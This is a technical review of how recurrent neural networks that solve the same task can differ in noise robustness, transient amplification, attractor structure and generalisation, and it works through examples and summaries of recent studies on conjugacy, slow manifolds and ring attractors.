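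Transforming the noise along with the state works only if the noise is part of the system being compared. Each network then consists of a velocity f and a noise intensity, and a conjugacy must match both. By that standard, the two latches with D = 0.02 are not equivalent. If every unit receives independent noise of a fixed intensity, a relabelling preserves the noise only if its matrix of derivatives H satisfies HHᵀ = I everywhere. This leaves rotations, reflections and shifts, which are also the maps that preserve the size of a disturbance.

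Some methods model the noise explicitly. *Drift-Diffusion Matching* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely, 2026) trains recurrent networks to reproduce a chosen stochastic system within a low-dimensional subspace, and *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues) fits noisy networks to recordings. Both methods yield a description of the network's noise, so one could check whether a relabelling matches the noise in addition to the dynamics.

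Even a rotation does not preserve the effect of damage. Suppose that in a network of 100 units, unit 1 is a latch with a = 1 and the other 99 simply decay, each following dx/dt = −x. Silencing unit 1 destroys the memory. Now rotate the state space so that the latch variable s is spread equally over all the units:

dy/dt = −y + w(2s − s³), with s = w·y,

where every entry of w is 0.1. The two networks are orthogonally equivalent and equally resistant to independent noise. But if one unit of the rotated network falls silent, the rest obey ds/dt = 0.98s − 0.99s³. The stable points move only from ±1 to about ±0.995, so the memory survives the loss of any single unit.

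### Equal eigenvalues, unequal amplification

A linear relabelling can also change how a network responds before it settles. Compare two networks with the matrices

A₁ = [[−1, 0], [0, −2]] and A₂ = [[−1, 10], [0, −2]].

Both have eigenvalues −1 and −2, and the map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ − 10x₂, x₂) carries the dynamics of the uncoupled network, A₁, onto those of the coupled one, A₂. Start each network at (0, 1). In the uncoupled network, the activity of unit 2 decays and unit 1 stays silent. In the coupled network, unit 1 follows

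x₁(t) = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)),

which rises from zero to a peak of 2.5 at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, and then dies away.

The relabelling explains this growth even though no mode grows. The state (0, 1) of the coupled network corresponds to (10, 1) in the uncoupled one, where the activity starts large and only decays. In the coupled network, the same state is the sum of two large components, (10, 0) and (−10, 1), which almost cancel. The second component decays twice as fast as the first, so the cancellation weakens and the activity initially grows.

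*Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) attributes this effect to non-orthogonal eigenvectors, which make a matrix non-normal. The eigenvectors of A₂ are only about 6° apart. Replacing the 10 in A₂ with a larger number k raises the peak to k/4 without changing the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues don't limit the amplification. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) derives the same linear growth for two-unit networks in general, when the non-normality is large and the eigenvalues are fixed.

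Amplification depends on the direction of the disturbance. A push along unit 1 of the coupled network decays, but independent noise on each unit pushes in every direction, so the network always amplifies some of it. If each unit receives noise of intensity D, the long-run variance of unit 1 is D in the uncoupled network and 53D/3, nearly 18 times as much, in the coupled one. The variance of unit 2 is D/2 in both.

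Two networks can have large fluctuations for different reasons. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner, 2012) distinguishes large, slow fluctuations, which come from eigenvalues close to instability, from large, fast ones, which come from non-normality. Comparing eigenvalues can reveal only the slow kind. The paper also calculates that random networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons produce very little fast amplification unless they also slow down, which means that strong fast amplification requires structured connections.

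Trained networks seem to acquire some non-normality. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports at least a small amount after training in every network examined, including those that started with normal or orthogonal matrices. The effect of non-normality is therefore relevant to trained networks, although its size will vary.

### Activity against noise in a memory task

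Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, work out what such amplification costs. Their linear network receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. With dynamics matrix A, input vector b and readout vector c, the requirement is

cᵀ e^(Aτ) b = 1.

Let x(t) = e^(At) b be the activity after a unit pulse, and let q(t) = e^(Aᵀt) c. Each entry of q(t) is the effect that a unit disturbance to the corresponding unit has on the output t time units later. If noise enters every unit independently, the variance it adds to the output is proportional to the integral of |q(t)|² over t.

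At any time t during the delay, q(τ − t)·x(t) = cᵀ e^(Aτ) b = 1. The lengths of the two vectors must therefore multiply to at least 1 throughout, so if the activity is small, the output must be sensitive to disturbances. Integrating over time gives

E_x E_q ≥ τ²,

where E_x is the total squared activity and E_q is the total squared sensitivity.

Changing coordinates preserves the product q·x but can change the lengths of q and x. The bound therefore applies equally to all linearly equivalent networks that perform the task, but these networks can fall at different points along the trade-off. The simplest case is to multiply c by some α > 1 and divide b by α. The new network has the same matrix A and the same input-output map, and the relabelling h(x) = x/α matches its dynamics, input and readout to those of the original. Its squared activity falls by a factor of α², but the variance of its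 output noise rises by the same factor. Qian and Pehlevan fix the length of c at 1 because otherwise an optimizer could make the activity arbitrarily small.

With that length fixed, they optimized networks for different mixtures of small weights and low activity. Optimizing for small weights favoured a single slow mode that holds the stimulus throughout the delay. Networks optimized for low activity tended to have long, chain-like connections that keep the signal faint and then amplify it in time for the readout, and these networks were the most sensitive to noise. In tanh networks trained on a similar task, low activity also went with larger errors under noise, although the exact bound no longer applies.

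These experiments hold the task constant and let the dynamics vary, so only the rescaled pairs, not the optimized networks, are examples of conjugate networks with different robustness. Amplification can strengthen a signal along with the noise, so it is not always harmful. Qian and Pehlevan note that a network optimized for signal-to-noise ratio may benefit from amplifying connections if its input weights are well chosen. They measure noise on an absolute scale because their task fixes the size of the output signal.

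They also trained networks to match recordings from a motor area of the mouse cortex, using only the part of the activity related to the animal's choice. When the training put more weight on low activity, pushing the network's activity along directions in which it normally varies little could then flip the network's choice. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, can therefore miss the directions in which a network is most vulnerable.

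### Readout size in trained networks

The length of the readout vector also affects what networks learn. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, start from the identity

z = ρ |w| |x|,

where z is the output, w the readout vector, x the state and ρ the correlation between w and x. The task fixes the size of z, and robust dynamics need a fairly large x. A network with a small w must then make ρ large, so its strongest patterns of activity point along the readout. Schuessler and colleagues call this regime aligned. In the oblique regime, w is large and the strongest patterns are nearly perpendicular to it.

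They trained networks of 512 tanh units on five tasks, including the three-bit flip-flop and context-dependent integration, with five networks per condition. The readout vector w had an initial length of either about 0.04 or about 1. Training changed all the weights, but the difference in readout length remained. Networks with small readouts became aligned, and those with large readouts became oblique.

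In one experiment, networks of 256 units had to produce a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation. In an aligned network, the two strongest patterns of activity reproduced 99% of the variance of the output. In an oblique network, the two strongest patterns reproduced less than 1%, and a good reconstruction needed eight.

The two regimes also responded differently to a sudden push. Schuessler and colleagues moved the state the same distance along the readout direction in an aligned and an oblique network. The oblique network's output initially jumped much further, to about 80 times its normal amplitude, but returned to its unperturbed course. The aligned network's output jumped less but showed a lasting change. Across the five tasks, aligned networks were about equally vulnerable to pushes along the readout and along their strongest activity patterns, while oblique networks recovered much better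 from pushes along the readout. Which network is more robust depends on whether one measures the output immediately or later.

The regimes also differed in how noise affected their activity. In aligned networks, activity fluctuated more along the readout than along a random direction, and in oblique networks it fluctuated less. Schuessler and colleagues attribute this to a negative feedback loop that oblique networks develop gradually during training. The loop suppresses noise along the readout, which a large readout would otherwise amplify in the output. Networks trained with large readouts and no noise had unstable solutions, so the oblique regime depends on training noise as well as on the readout.

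Within each task, Schuessler and colleagues kept the architecture, network size and noise level the same and varied the initial readout, although three of the five tasks also used different learning rates for the two regimes. They did not keep the dynamics the same, and they compared activity patterns up to rotation without testing conjugacy. The feedback loop makes disturbances along the readout fade faster, which probably changes the eigenvalues. If it does, the networks cannot be smoothly conjugate. The study's results are good evidence that networks can solve the same task with different robustness, but not that conjugate networks can.

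### Measures that include noise

Comparing average activity cannot reveal a difference in noise. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces stochastic shape metrics, which compare networks by the whole distribution of their responses to each input. One version uses the Wasserstein distance between these distributions. For Gaussian noise, the squared distance is the sum of a term comparing the average responses and a term comparing the response covariances. The metrics ignore rotations and reflections but not stretching.

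Duong and colleagues tested the stochastic metric on 99 artificial two-unit networks that had identical average responses to five inputs and differed only in the amount of noise and its correlation between the units. The metric recovered how the networks were arranged along these two dimensions, which standard similarity measures could not do. Comparing only the covariances also failed, because a 90° rotation can make opposite correlations look the same.

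These networks had no dynamics. For a network that changes over time, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, start from

x(t) = A x(t−1) + b(t) + Σ(t) w(t),

where b is the input drive, w is standard Gaussian noise and Σ sets its size and correlations. The covariance P of the state at each time then obeys

P(t) = A P(t−1) Aᵀ + Σ(t) Σ(t)ᵀ.

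The input drive does not appear in this equation. Covariances can therefore distinguish two networks with different internal dynamics even if their inputs make the average trajectories identical, provided both networks receive the same noise.

If the noise is allowed to differ between systems, their covariances can also be made to match. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues showed this by extending the three-system test that Ostrow and colleagues had used for DSA. They tuned both the inputs and the noise until the systems had the same averages and covariances at each moment, and stochastic shape metrics could no longer distinguish the systems.

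Their solution, the causal optimal-transport distance, also compares how activity at one time covaries with activity at another. It matches the random trajectories of the two systems without using information from the future. Suppose one neuron moves slightly up or down at the first step and then continues in the same direction, while another stays silent until a random jump at the second step. With an early movement of standard deviation 0.5 and a final one of 1.5, the stochastic shape distance between the neurons is 0.5 and the causal distance is about 1.58. The causal distance is larger because the first neuron's early activity predicts its final activity and the second neuron's does not.

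The causal distance separated the three matched systems, and so did DSA with well-chosen settings. But Nejatbakhsh and colleagues report that DSA does not distinguish systems that differ only in noise level. Behrad and colleagues count robustness to noise as an advantage of their faster version of DSA, which makes sense if noise is a nuisance in the recording. That robustness is a drawback if the question is how well a network tolerates noise.

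A distance that includes noise does not necessarily measure robustness. The causal distance would separate the latches with a = 1 and a = 0.5 even without noise, because their stable points lie at different distances from zero. It would also separate them if the noise had been rescaled to give both the same escape time. Because it uses only averages and covariances, it may miss features of rare jumps between wells, which a Gaussian model does not describe. Comparing robustness requires applying the same noise or the same push to both networks and measuring the effect on their outputs.

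### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the robustness of trained networks known to be conjugate. Godara and colleagues come closest, but they use their exactly conjugate pairs to test similarity scores and do not measure how the systems respond to noise. A score that detects conjugacy perfectly would assign the two latches a distance of zero, whatever their escape times.

Such pairs are easy to construct from ReLU networks. Take a trained network of the form

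dx/dt = −x + W ReLU(x) + Bu,  y = C ReLU(x).

Suppose we double a ReLU network's input weights B and starting state, halve its readout weights C, and leave its recurrent weights W unchanged. Since ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x), the map h(x) = 2x matches the two networks' dynamics, inputs and readouts, so their noise-free outputs are identical. If every unit receives the same noise as before, the new network behaves like the original with noise of half the amplitude, but its activity is twice as large.

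The same construction does not work for tanh networks, because tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x). Tanh networks with the same input-output map can differ in their robustness to independent noise only if at least one violates a condition of Albertini and Sontag's theorem, for example by having redundant units like the double latch.

For a rescaled ReLU pair, we can already derive algebraically how noise affects each network. An experiment would be more informative if it measured how much independently trained networks vary in scale, and whether training with noise leads to larger activity.

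## Discrete attractors and slow manifolds as solutions to one memory task

Some memory tasks require a network to hold a graded value over a delay. The value might be a magnitude between two limits, such as the strength of a stimulus, or an angle, which wraps around, such as an animal's heading. The three-bit memory task had only eight patterns to store, but no finite set of stable fixed points can represent every graded value exactly.

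A network can store a continuous value during a delay with a continuous attractor, which has a fixed point for every value. It can also use a few discrete fixed points, in which case the state moves to one of them and the network stores a rounded value. Or it can use a slow manifold, on which the state drifts so little during the delay that the error hardly matters. A slow manifold may contain isolated fixed points or a limit cycle.

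A topological conjugacy preserves the number of fixed points, so a continuum of fixed points, a finite set of fixed points and a limit cycle cannot be conjugate to one another. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with these different dynamics can still do the task almost equally well if the delay is not too long.

### A line attractor made of two units

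Their simplest example stores a magnitude in two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂),  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point, as long as neither activity is negative. The network can therefore store any number from 0 to 1 as the value of x₁. The Jacobian has the eigenvalue 0 along this line segment and −2 across it.

Let eᵢⱼ be a small random change in the recurrent weight from unit j to unit i, drawn independently for each of the four weights. If unit 1 is silent, unit 2 settles at 1/(1 − e₂₂). Unit 1 then stays silent only if the inhibition it receives is at least 1, which requires e₂₂ ≥ e₁₂. Similarly, the state with only unit 1 active requires e₁₁ ≥ e₂₁. Each condition holds with probability 1/2. (The paper prints both inequalities reversed, which does not affect the probabilities.)

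If both conditions hold, which happens with probability 1/4, the network has a stable fixed point at each end of the old segment and a saddle in between. Otherwise it has a single stable fixed point. A line attractor remains only for a set of weights with probability zero.

In the long run, the network with three fixed points retains one of two values and the network with one fixed point retains nothing, but over a short delay they can be hard to tell apart. Ságodi and colleagues give an example of each, and multiplying all the weight changes in both examples by 1/100 gives slow eigenvalues of −0.003 and 0.003. The state still approaches the segment with a time constant of about half a time unit, but it drifts along it with a time constant of over 300. If the stored value starts 0.25 away from the middle fixed point, then after 10 time units it has moved about 0.0074 towards that point in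 the network where the point is stable, and about 0.0076 away from it in the network where the point is unstable.

### The persistent manifold theorem

Ságodi and colleagues explain this similarity with a theorem by Fenichel, which they call the persistent manifold theorem. Let y be the position along a continuous attractor and z the displacement away from it. After a change of size ε to the network, these variables obey

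dy/dt = ε g(y, z, ε),  dz/dt = h(y, z, ε).

When ε = 0, y does not change, so any value of y is a stored memory. The theorem applies if the equations are smooth, the attractor is bounded and includes its edges, and all displacements away from it decay at rates above some positive minimum, a condition called normal hyperbolicity. For small enough ε, the changed network then has a slow manifold of the same shape as the old attractor, such as a ring or a line segment, at a distance of order ε from it. The slow manifold still attracts nearby states, and a state on it can leave only through an edge, but the state now drifts along it at a speed of order ε.

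The theorem does not specify how small ε must be for a particular network. The two-unit example also has kinks where a unit's output becomes zero, so the smooth version of the theorem does not cover it. Ságodi and colleagues therefore analyze the possible perturbations of this example directly.

The theorem implies that on a ring, apart from exceptional cases, either stable points and saddles alternate in equal numbers or the state circulates. Ságodi and colleagues found this pattern in several published models of circular memory. One is a model of the fruit fly's heading circuit, whose six-neuron version has a hexagonal continuous attractor. Random changes to its weights left 2 to 12 isolated fixed points, but the ring survived. Another type of model has an exact ring attractor only with infinitely many units. Simulated finite networks of this type had a few stable points on a ring, and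 in very small networks even the ring disappeared.

The theorem may also explain why Sussillo and Barak's network for averaging two pulses kept its approximate plane of fixed points when they added random noise to its weights.

A partial converse also holds. If the state moves along an attracting slow manifold at a speed of at most η, subtracting that motion from the network's equations produces a continuous attractor and changes the velocity by at most η everywhere. Ságodi and colleagues therefore use the maximum speed on the manifold to measure the network's distance from a continuous attractor. The converse is only partial because Fenichel's theorem also requires the derivatives of the change to be small, which subtracting the motion does not guarantee.

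A slow ring is of little use if it does not attract nearby states. Ságodi and colleagues show this with a network of ten tanh units, built by a method that prescribes the dynamics at only three points of a ring. Disturbances within the plane of the ring died away, but disturbances out of the plane typically drove the state away from the ring, even when they were as small as 10⁻⁵.

### A bound on memory error

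The maximum speed also limits how much a memory can degrade. If x(0) is the initial state on the manifold and v is the maximum drift speed, then

mean of |x(t) − x(0)| ≤ v t,

where the mean is over all starting positions on the manifold. The proof takes one line. In time t the state travels a distance of at most vt, and it cannot end up farther from its start than it has travelled. This is true of every starting position, so the bound limits the worst error as well as the mean.

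The bound is most informative for short delays. On a manifold of finite size, the error cannot exceed the greatest distance between two points, so for large t the bound is larger than any possible error. The bound also leaves out noise, which can move the state even without drift.

### Four rings

A ring whose speed and number of fixed points can vary separately shows how each affects the memory. This is a constructed example and does not come from Ságodi and colleagues. Let the stored angle θ, in radians, obey

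dθ/dt = −ε sin(Nθ).

The ring has N evenly spaced stable points with N unstable points midway between them, and the maximum speed is ε. If we measure θ from the nearest stable point, the solution is

tan(Nθ(t)/2) = e^(−εNt) tan(Nθ(0)/2).

The error is at most εt, by the drift bound, and at most π/N, the distance from a stable point to the edge of its basin. The table compares three such rings with a fourth on which the angle advances at a constant speed of 0.0005, so the whole ring is a limit cycle. Time is in steps and errors are in radians.

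| Ring | Mean error after 256 steps | Worst error after 256 steps | Worst error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 4, ε = 0.05 | 0.393 | 0.785 | π/4 ≈ 0.785 |
| N = 4, ε = 0.0005 | 0.080 | 0.127 | π/4 ≈ 0.785 |
| N = 12, ε = 0.0005 | 0.072 | 0.117 | π/12 ≈ 0.262 |
| Constant speed of 0.0005 | 0.128 | 0.128 | π ≈ 3.142 |

The two rings with N = 4 are topologically conjugate. A map h that proves it is

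tan(2h(θ)) = sign(θ) |tan(2θ)|^0.01,

again with angles measured from the nearest stable point. It works like the map between the fast and slow leaky units, with tan(2θ) in place of a unit's activity, and it leaves all eight fixed points where they are.

After 256 steps, however, the fast ring has multiplied tan(2θ) by e^(−51.2), or about 6 × 10⁻²³, and practically every starting angle has collapsed to the nearest quarter turn. The slow ring still holds every angle to within 0.128 radians, or about 7°.

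The slow rings with N = 4 and N = 12 are not conjugate, or even orbitally equivalent, because one has 8 fixed points and the other has 24. Yet the same error bound of 0.128 radians applies to both over 256 steps, and their actual errors are close. The difference in fixed points matters only at much longer delays. After 5,000 steps, the worst error is about 0.78 radians for N = 4 and 0.26 radians for N = 12.

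Topological conjugacy thus does not predict performance on this task. It puts the fast and slow rings with N = 4 in the same class, although only the slow one solves the task. It also puts the slow ring with N = 4, the slow ring with N = 12 and the limit cycle in three different classes, although each solves the task to within 0.128 radians.

Smooth conjugacy, a stricter definition of equivalence, corrects only the first failure. It separates the fast ring from the slow one because the eigenvalues at their stable points are −0.2 and −0.002. But it also separates slow rings with ε = 0.0005 and ε = 0.0004, which perform almost identically.

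For long delays, the number of stable points becomes more informative, but their positions also matter. Four stable points crowded into one quarter of the ring, with unstable points between them, give a flow conjugate to that of four evenly spaced stable points. However, some angles in the other three quarters would end up at least 3π/4 radians from where they started, which is three times the worst error for even spacing.

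A good memory does not require a low speed. On a ring with N = 1,000 evenly spaced attractors and a maximum speed of ε = 0.05 radians per step, the state settles quickly but never moves more than π/1,000, or about 0.003 radians, even though the drift bound after 256 steps is 12.8 radians, about two full turns.

The limit cycle produces the same error at every angle, so a readout given the elapsed time could subtract the rotation and recover the original angle. A fixed readout cannot, and its error reaches π after half a turn.

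The fly model gives a less artificial version of the comparison between the rings with N = 4. Ságodi and colleagues scaled changes to its weights up and down. Over a range of sizes, the number of fixed points depended on the direction of a change but not on its size. The persistent manifold theorem implies that smaller changes cause slower drift. Two flows on a ring with the same number of alternating stable and unstable points are topologically conjugate, because one can match the trajectories between neighbouring fixed points by time. So if the counts of fixed points are right, changes of different sizes in the same direction give conjugate flows on the ring within that range, but the networks forget at different speeds.

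### Networks trained to hold an angle

Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks to see which solutions they learn. In the main, 256-step task, a network started from a given angle, received an angular velocity at each step, and had to output the sine and cosine of the current angle. In a second, 512-step task, the network saw a target on a circle and had to report its direction after a delay of 50 to 400 steps.

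They used GRUs, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks with one of three activation functions (ReLU, tanh or rectified tanh). They trained ten networks of each type at each of three sizes: 64, 128 and 256 units. The LSTMs had half as many units, to keep the number of parameters similar. They added noise to the networks' states during training. They excluded networks from the error analysis if their normalized squared error on test trials was above 1%.

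To find the slow manifold, the researchers ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial and kept the parts of the trajectories where the speed had fallen below a thousandth of its maximum. They fitted a closed curve through these states and sampled the direction of drift at 1,024 points. A fixed point must lie wherever the direction reverses. It is stable if the drift on both sides points towards it and a saddle if the drift points away.

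Most solutions were rings with alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of fixed points varied widely between networks. Less often, the state moved on a slow torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that contained stable limit cycles and surrounded a repelling ring. Ságodi and colleagues plot the eigenvalues for two networks. In both, one eigenvalue stayed near zero all around the ring and the others were clearly separated from it, as normal hyperbolicity requires. They describe the manifolds in detail only for a representative set of networks and do not report how common each type was. Their linear readout may have limited the range of solutions, because some ways of storing an angle in oscillations may need a nonlinear readout.

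At the trained duration of 256 steps, the average error stayed below 256 times the maximum drift speed, as the bound predicts. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over this period. When the researchers calculated where each state would eventually settle, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. This matches the ring example, where N evenly spaced stable points give an average long-run error of π/(2N). Good performance over 256 steps was therefore a poor guide to performance over a much longer delay.

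Ságodi and colleagues also calculated how much information about the angle survives in the long run. If N basins have equal size, the final state preserves only which basin the angle started in, or log₂N bits. This is 2 bits for N = 4 and about 3.6 bits for N = 12.

No one tested these networks for conjugacy. Networks found to have different numbers of fixed points cannot be conjugate, unless the search missed some. It could miss a pair of fixed points that are closer together than the sampled positions. Ságodi and colleagues claim that the networks are all close to a continuous attractor, but closeness is a matter of degree and does not sort networks into classes. Two networks within a distance η of the same continuous attractor may be up to 2η apart.

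A network with a small memory error need not be close to a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues expect it to be close if it meets four conditions. The correspondence between activity and stored value must be smooth and nearly one-to-one, the value must drift slowly, and the network must tolerate both noise in its state and small changes to its weights. A network that stores a value by passing activity along a chain of units fails the first condition, because the same value corresponds to different patterns of activity at different times.

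### Slow manifolds that store two items

An earlier paper, *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (Ghazizadeh and Ching, 2021), compared slow manifolds with discrete attractors as mechanisms for working memory across 1,524 trained networks of 1,000 tanh units each. In each trial, the network received two noisy signals in sequence, each representing a handwritten zero or one, and had to output the sum of the two digits. It therefore had to remember only which of two digits it had seen, not a graded value.

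Ghazizadeh and Ching's training method corrected errors only during the delays and the response, so the network could behave in any way at other times. After training, they stopped each trial at the end of the first delay and let the network keep running without input.

| What the state did | Number of networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at a fixed point that represented the digit | 703 | 46% |
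| Drifted to one fixed point, whichever digit came first | 534 | 35% |
| Approached a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| Approached a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

The 534 networks that drifted to a shared fixed point held the digit on a slow manifold leading to that point. A list of stable fixed points would not show that such a network has a memory. Within the point's basin of attraction, the network's autonomous dynamics may even be topologically conjugate to those of a network that forgets its input immediately.

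The difference appeared when Ghazizadeh and Ching lengthened the delay. The networks with a fixed point for each digit were unaffected, even when the delay was five times as long as in training. Those that used a slow manifold tolerated delays up to twice the trained length, but their performance gradually declined beyond that.

Adding noise to the first stimulus had the opposite effect. The networks with a fixed point for each digit soon began to fail, because the noise built up and pushed the state into the wrong basin. The networks that used slow manifolds tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the stimulus. This is surprising, since people usually argue for discrete attractors on the grounds that their basins correct errors. A basin can correct a small displacement from a memory once the state is inside it, but not an error made while the stimulus is still arriving.

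Which solution a network learned also depended on how the researchers set it up before training. The networks fed their outputs back to themselves, and when this feedback was strong, most solutions had a fixed point for each digit. With weak feedback, only slow manifolds and limit cycles emerged. The proportions in the table therefore reflect the settings that Ghazizadeh and Ching tested and are weak evidence of how common each solution is in general.

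### Flatter rings through divisive normalization

In August 2026, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, asked whether a network's architecture can favour flatter rings. In divisive normalization, which neuroscientists have observed in many cortical circuits, pooled activity divides a neuron's response. Leaving out noise, their network obeys

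τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I)/(η + G),  τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R),

where R is the activity of the excitatory units, G that of the inhibitory units, I the input, and η a positive constant that prevents division by zero. When activity rises, G rises too and scales down the drive to the excitatory units.

Gu and colleagues trained this divisive network, GRUs and LSTMs on tasks modelled on those of Ságodi and colleagues, with five random starts for each configuration. On the velocity task, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly formed alternating stable points and saddles. The divisive networks often had more saddles than stable points, along with some limit cycles and some fixed points that the researchers classed as marginal. Their maximum drift speed was lower than that of the GRUs and LSTMs. About 90% of the divisive networks formed a ring that met the researchers' criteria, compared with less than half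 of the GRUs and LSTMs.

On the delay task, most of the fixed points in the divisive networks were marginal, which Gu and colleagues interpret as close to a true continuous attractor. But they class a point as marginal if its largest eigenvalue is within 0.001 of 1 in magnitude, where 1 means no growth or decay per step. The ring with N = 4 has only eight fixed points, yet its stable points would meet this criterion for any ε below about 0.00025. A marginal classification therefore shows that the drift is slow but doesn't establish that the network has a continuum of fixed points.

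The same tolerance may explain why the velocity task produced more saddles than stable points. Stable and unstable points must alternate around an attracting ring, so there should be equally many of each. But a weakly stable point would count as marginal, and a more strongly unstable neighbour as a saddle.

Gu and colleagues could not get GRUs or LSTMs to learn the delay task at any learning rate they tried. They attribute the failure to a bias towards discrete attractors, which would pull the state away from the stored angle during the delay. Discrete attractors alone cannot explain the failure, because simple networks in the study by Ságodi and colleagues had isolated fixed points and still learned a similar task. The outcome depends on whether the state drifts towards those points slowly enough to preserve the angle through the delay.

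To isolate the effect of division, Gu and colleagues replaced it with subtraction. The subtractive networks also had mostly marginal points on the delay task, but on the velocity task they had many more stable points than the divisive networks. The type of inhibition therefore affected the ring mainly when the input kept changing.

Gu and colleagues report that flat rings are at a disadvantage over much longer delays. Noise moves the stored angle along a flat ring in a random walk, while the stable points of the subtractive networks limit the error. Suppose that, in the ring example, noise changes the angle at each step by a random amount with a variance of 0.0002. On a perfect ring attractor, the typical (root-mean-square) error after t steps is √(0.0002t), or about 0.23 radians after 256 steps. On the fast ring with N = 4, rounding to the nearest quarter turn gives a typical error of about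 0.45 radians, but the error hardly grows afterwards because noise this weak almost never carries the state into another basin. The continuous attractor is therefore more accurate for about the first 1,000 steps, after which the four fixed points are more accurate.

This result is compatible with Ghazizadeh and Ching's finding that discrete attractors were less robust, because they added noise to the stimulus, before the network had settled on a memory. Here the noise acts throughout the delay, when the state is already in a basin that can correct small errors.

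### Discrete and line attractors in animals

Neuroscientists have reported evidence for both kinds of attractor in the brain. Among the experiments that Ságodi and colleagues cite, Inagaki and colleagues (2019) attribute persistent activity in the frontal cortex to discrete attractors, while Nair and colleagues (2023) describe an approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus that encodes an aggressive state. Two 2024 studies also report hypothalamic or related line attractors. Liu and colleagues link one to female mating, and Vinograd and colleagues present causal evidence for one that encodes an affective state.

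These findings are compatible, since different brain areas may store different kinds of information in different ways. An experiment of limited length cannot distinguish a line attractor from a sufficiently slow manifold, so the word "approximate" is appropriate. If a delay lasts 10 seconds and researchers can decode an angle to within 5°, they may not notice a drift slower than half a degree per second. As Ságodi and colleagues point out, activity that changes slowly during a delay is therefore not evidence against an approximate continuous attractor.

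They suggest that experimenters perturb neural activity to test whether it returns to the manifold and whether changing its position on the manifold changes the memory. To distinguish discrete attractors from a continuum, experimenters would also need to push the state along the manifold by different amounts and then wait. With discrete attractors, the state should return after a small push and move to another memory after a large one, whereas on a continuous attractor it should stay where the push left it. The length of the wait is critical. On the slow ring with N = 4, a displaced state needs about 500 steps to get most of the way back to a nearby stable point, so a 50-step test would wrongly suggest a continuous attractor.

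## Same performance in training, different behaviour on new inputs

The memory networks with different numbers of fixed points performed alike until the delay became much longer than in training. Inputs can also differ from those in training in their value, timing or order, and may then push a network into states it does not use for the trained task.

### Solutions that separate after the target

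In the two-unit task of Turner and colleagues, the state must go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without any input, so differences between solutions can appear only over time. The solutions described earlier either stay near the target, keep cycling past it or decay to zero. These three kinds have different attractors, so no two of them are even orbitally equivalent.

Each network has only four weights. A plane through the weights of three example networks, one of each kind, captures 94% of the variation among all the solutions. On this plane, some solutions form a continuous band and others lie on separate islands. The band crosses a bifurcation, a boundary at which the attractors change. Gradually adjusting a network's weights along the band can therefore change its attractors while it continues to solve the task.

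Turner and colleagues also analyze a linear version, x(t+1) = Wx(t), in which the state must reach the target in two steps. One family of exact solutions, constructed here for illustration, has a W with rows (0, 0) and (c, 1/c). The activity of unit 2 is then:

| c | Step 1 | Step 2 (target: 1) | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
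| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The solution stays exact as c rises from 0.5 to 2, but at c = 1 the later activity changes from growth to decay. No path of exact solutions connects these solutions to the one at c = −1, because every solution must satisfy W₂₁(W₁₁ + W₂₂) = 1, so W₂₁ cannot pass through zero.

Larger networks also seem able to have different dynamics while performing about equally well on the training task. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from five networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop and moves their weights along directions that barely affect the task loss. Undirected walks made the dynamics about as different from the starting network's as those of independently trained networks are from one another, and walks steered towards different dynamics made the difference larger. These results are in tension with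 the conclusion in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that training on one task leads to equivalent dynamics, although they measure distances between dynamics and don't test for conjugacy.

### Three tasks with new timings and strengths

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks on each of three tasks with inputs. The networks had 20 to 50 units, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting weights.

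| Task | What the network receives | What it must output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | A Ready pulse, then a Set pulse 20 to 50 steps later | A Go pulse after the same interval again |
| Delayed discrimination | Two pulses with strengths from 2 to 10, separated by a delay | Which pulse was stronger |
| Interval discrimination | Two equal pulses that mark off two intervals of 10 to 30 steps | Which interval was longer |

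After training, they extended the intervals, strengths and delays beyond these ranges.

In interval reproduction, one network worked like a countdown. The Ready pulse started the state along a path that ended in a Go pulse, and the Set pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on that path. When Set came too late, the network had already produced Go. Another network used separate regions of state space for the two intervals. After Ready, its state followed an almost circular path, and it stayed on a limit cycle when Set did not arrive. This network could also respond to another Set pulse after producing Go.

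Two networks trained on delayed discrimination also remembered the first pulse differently, one storing its strength at slow points and the other on limit cycles. Although the second pulse arrived at a random phase of the cycle, both networks did well in training. With stronger pulses and longer delays, the oscillation appeared in the limit-cycle network's output. For interval discrimination, responses to new intervals again varied widely, but Turner and colleagues found them harder to relate to the activity in training.

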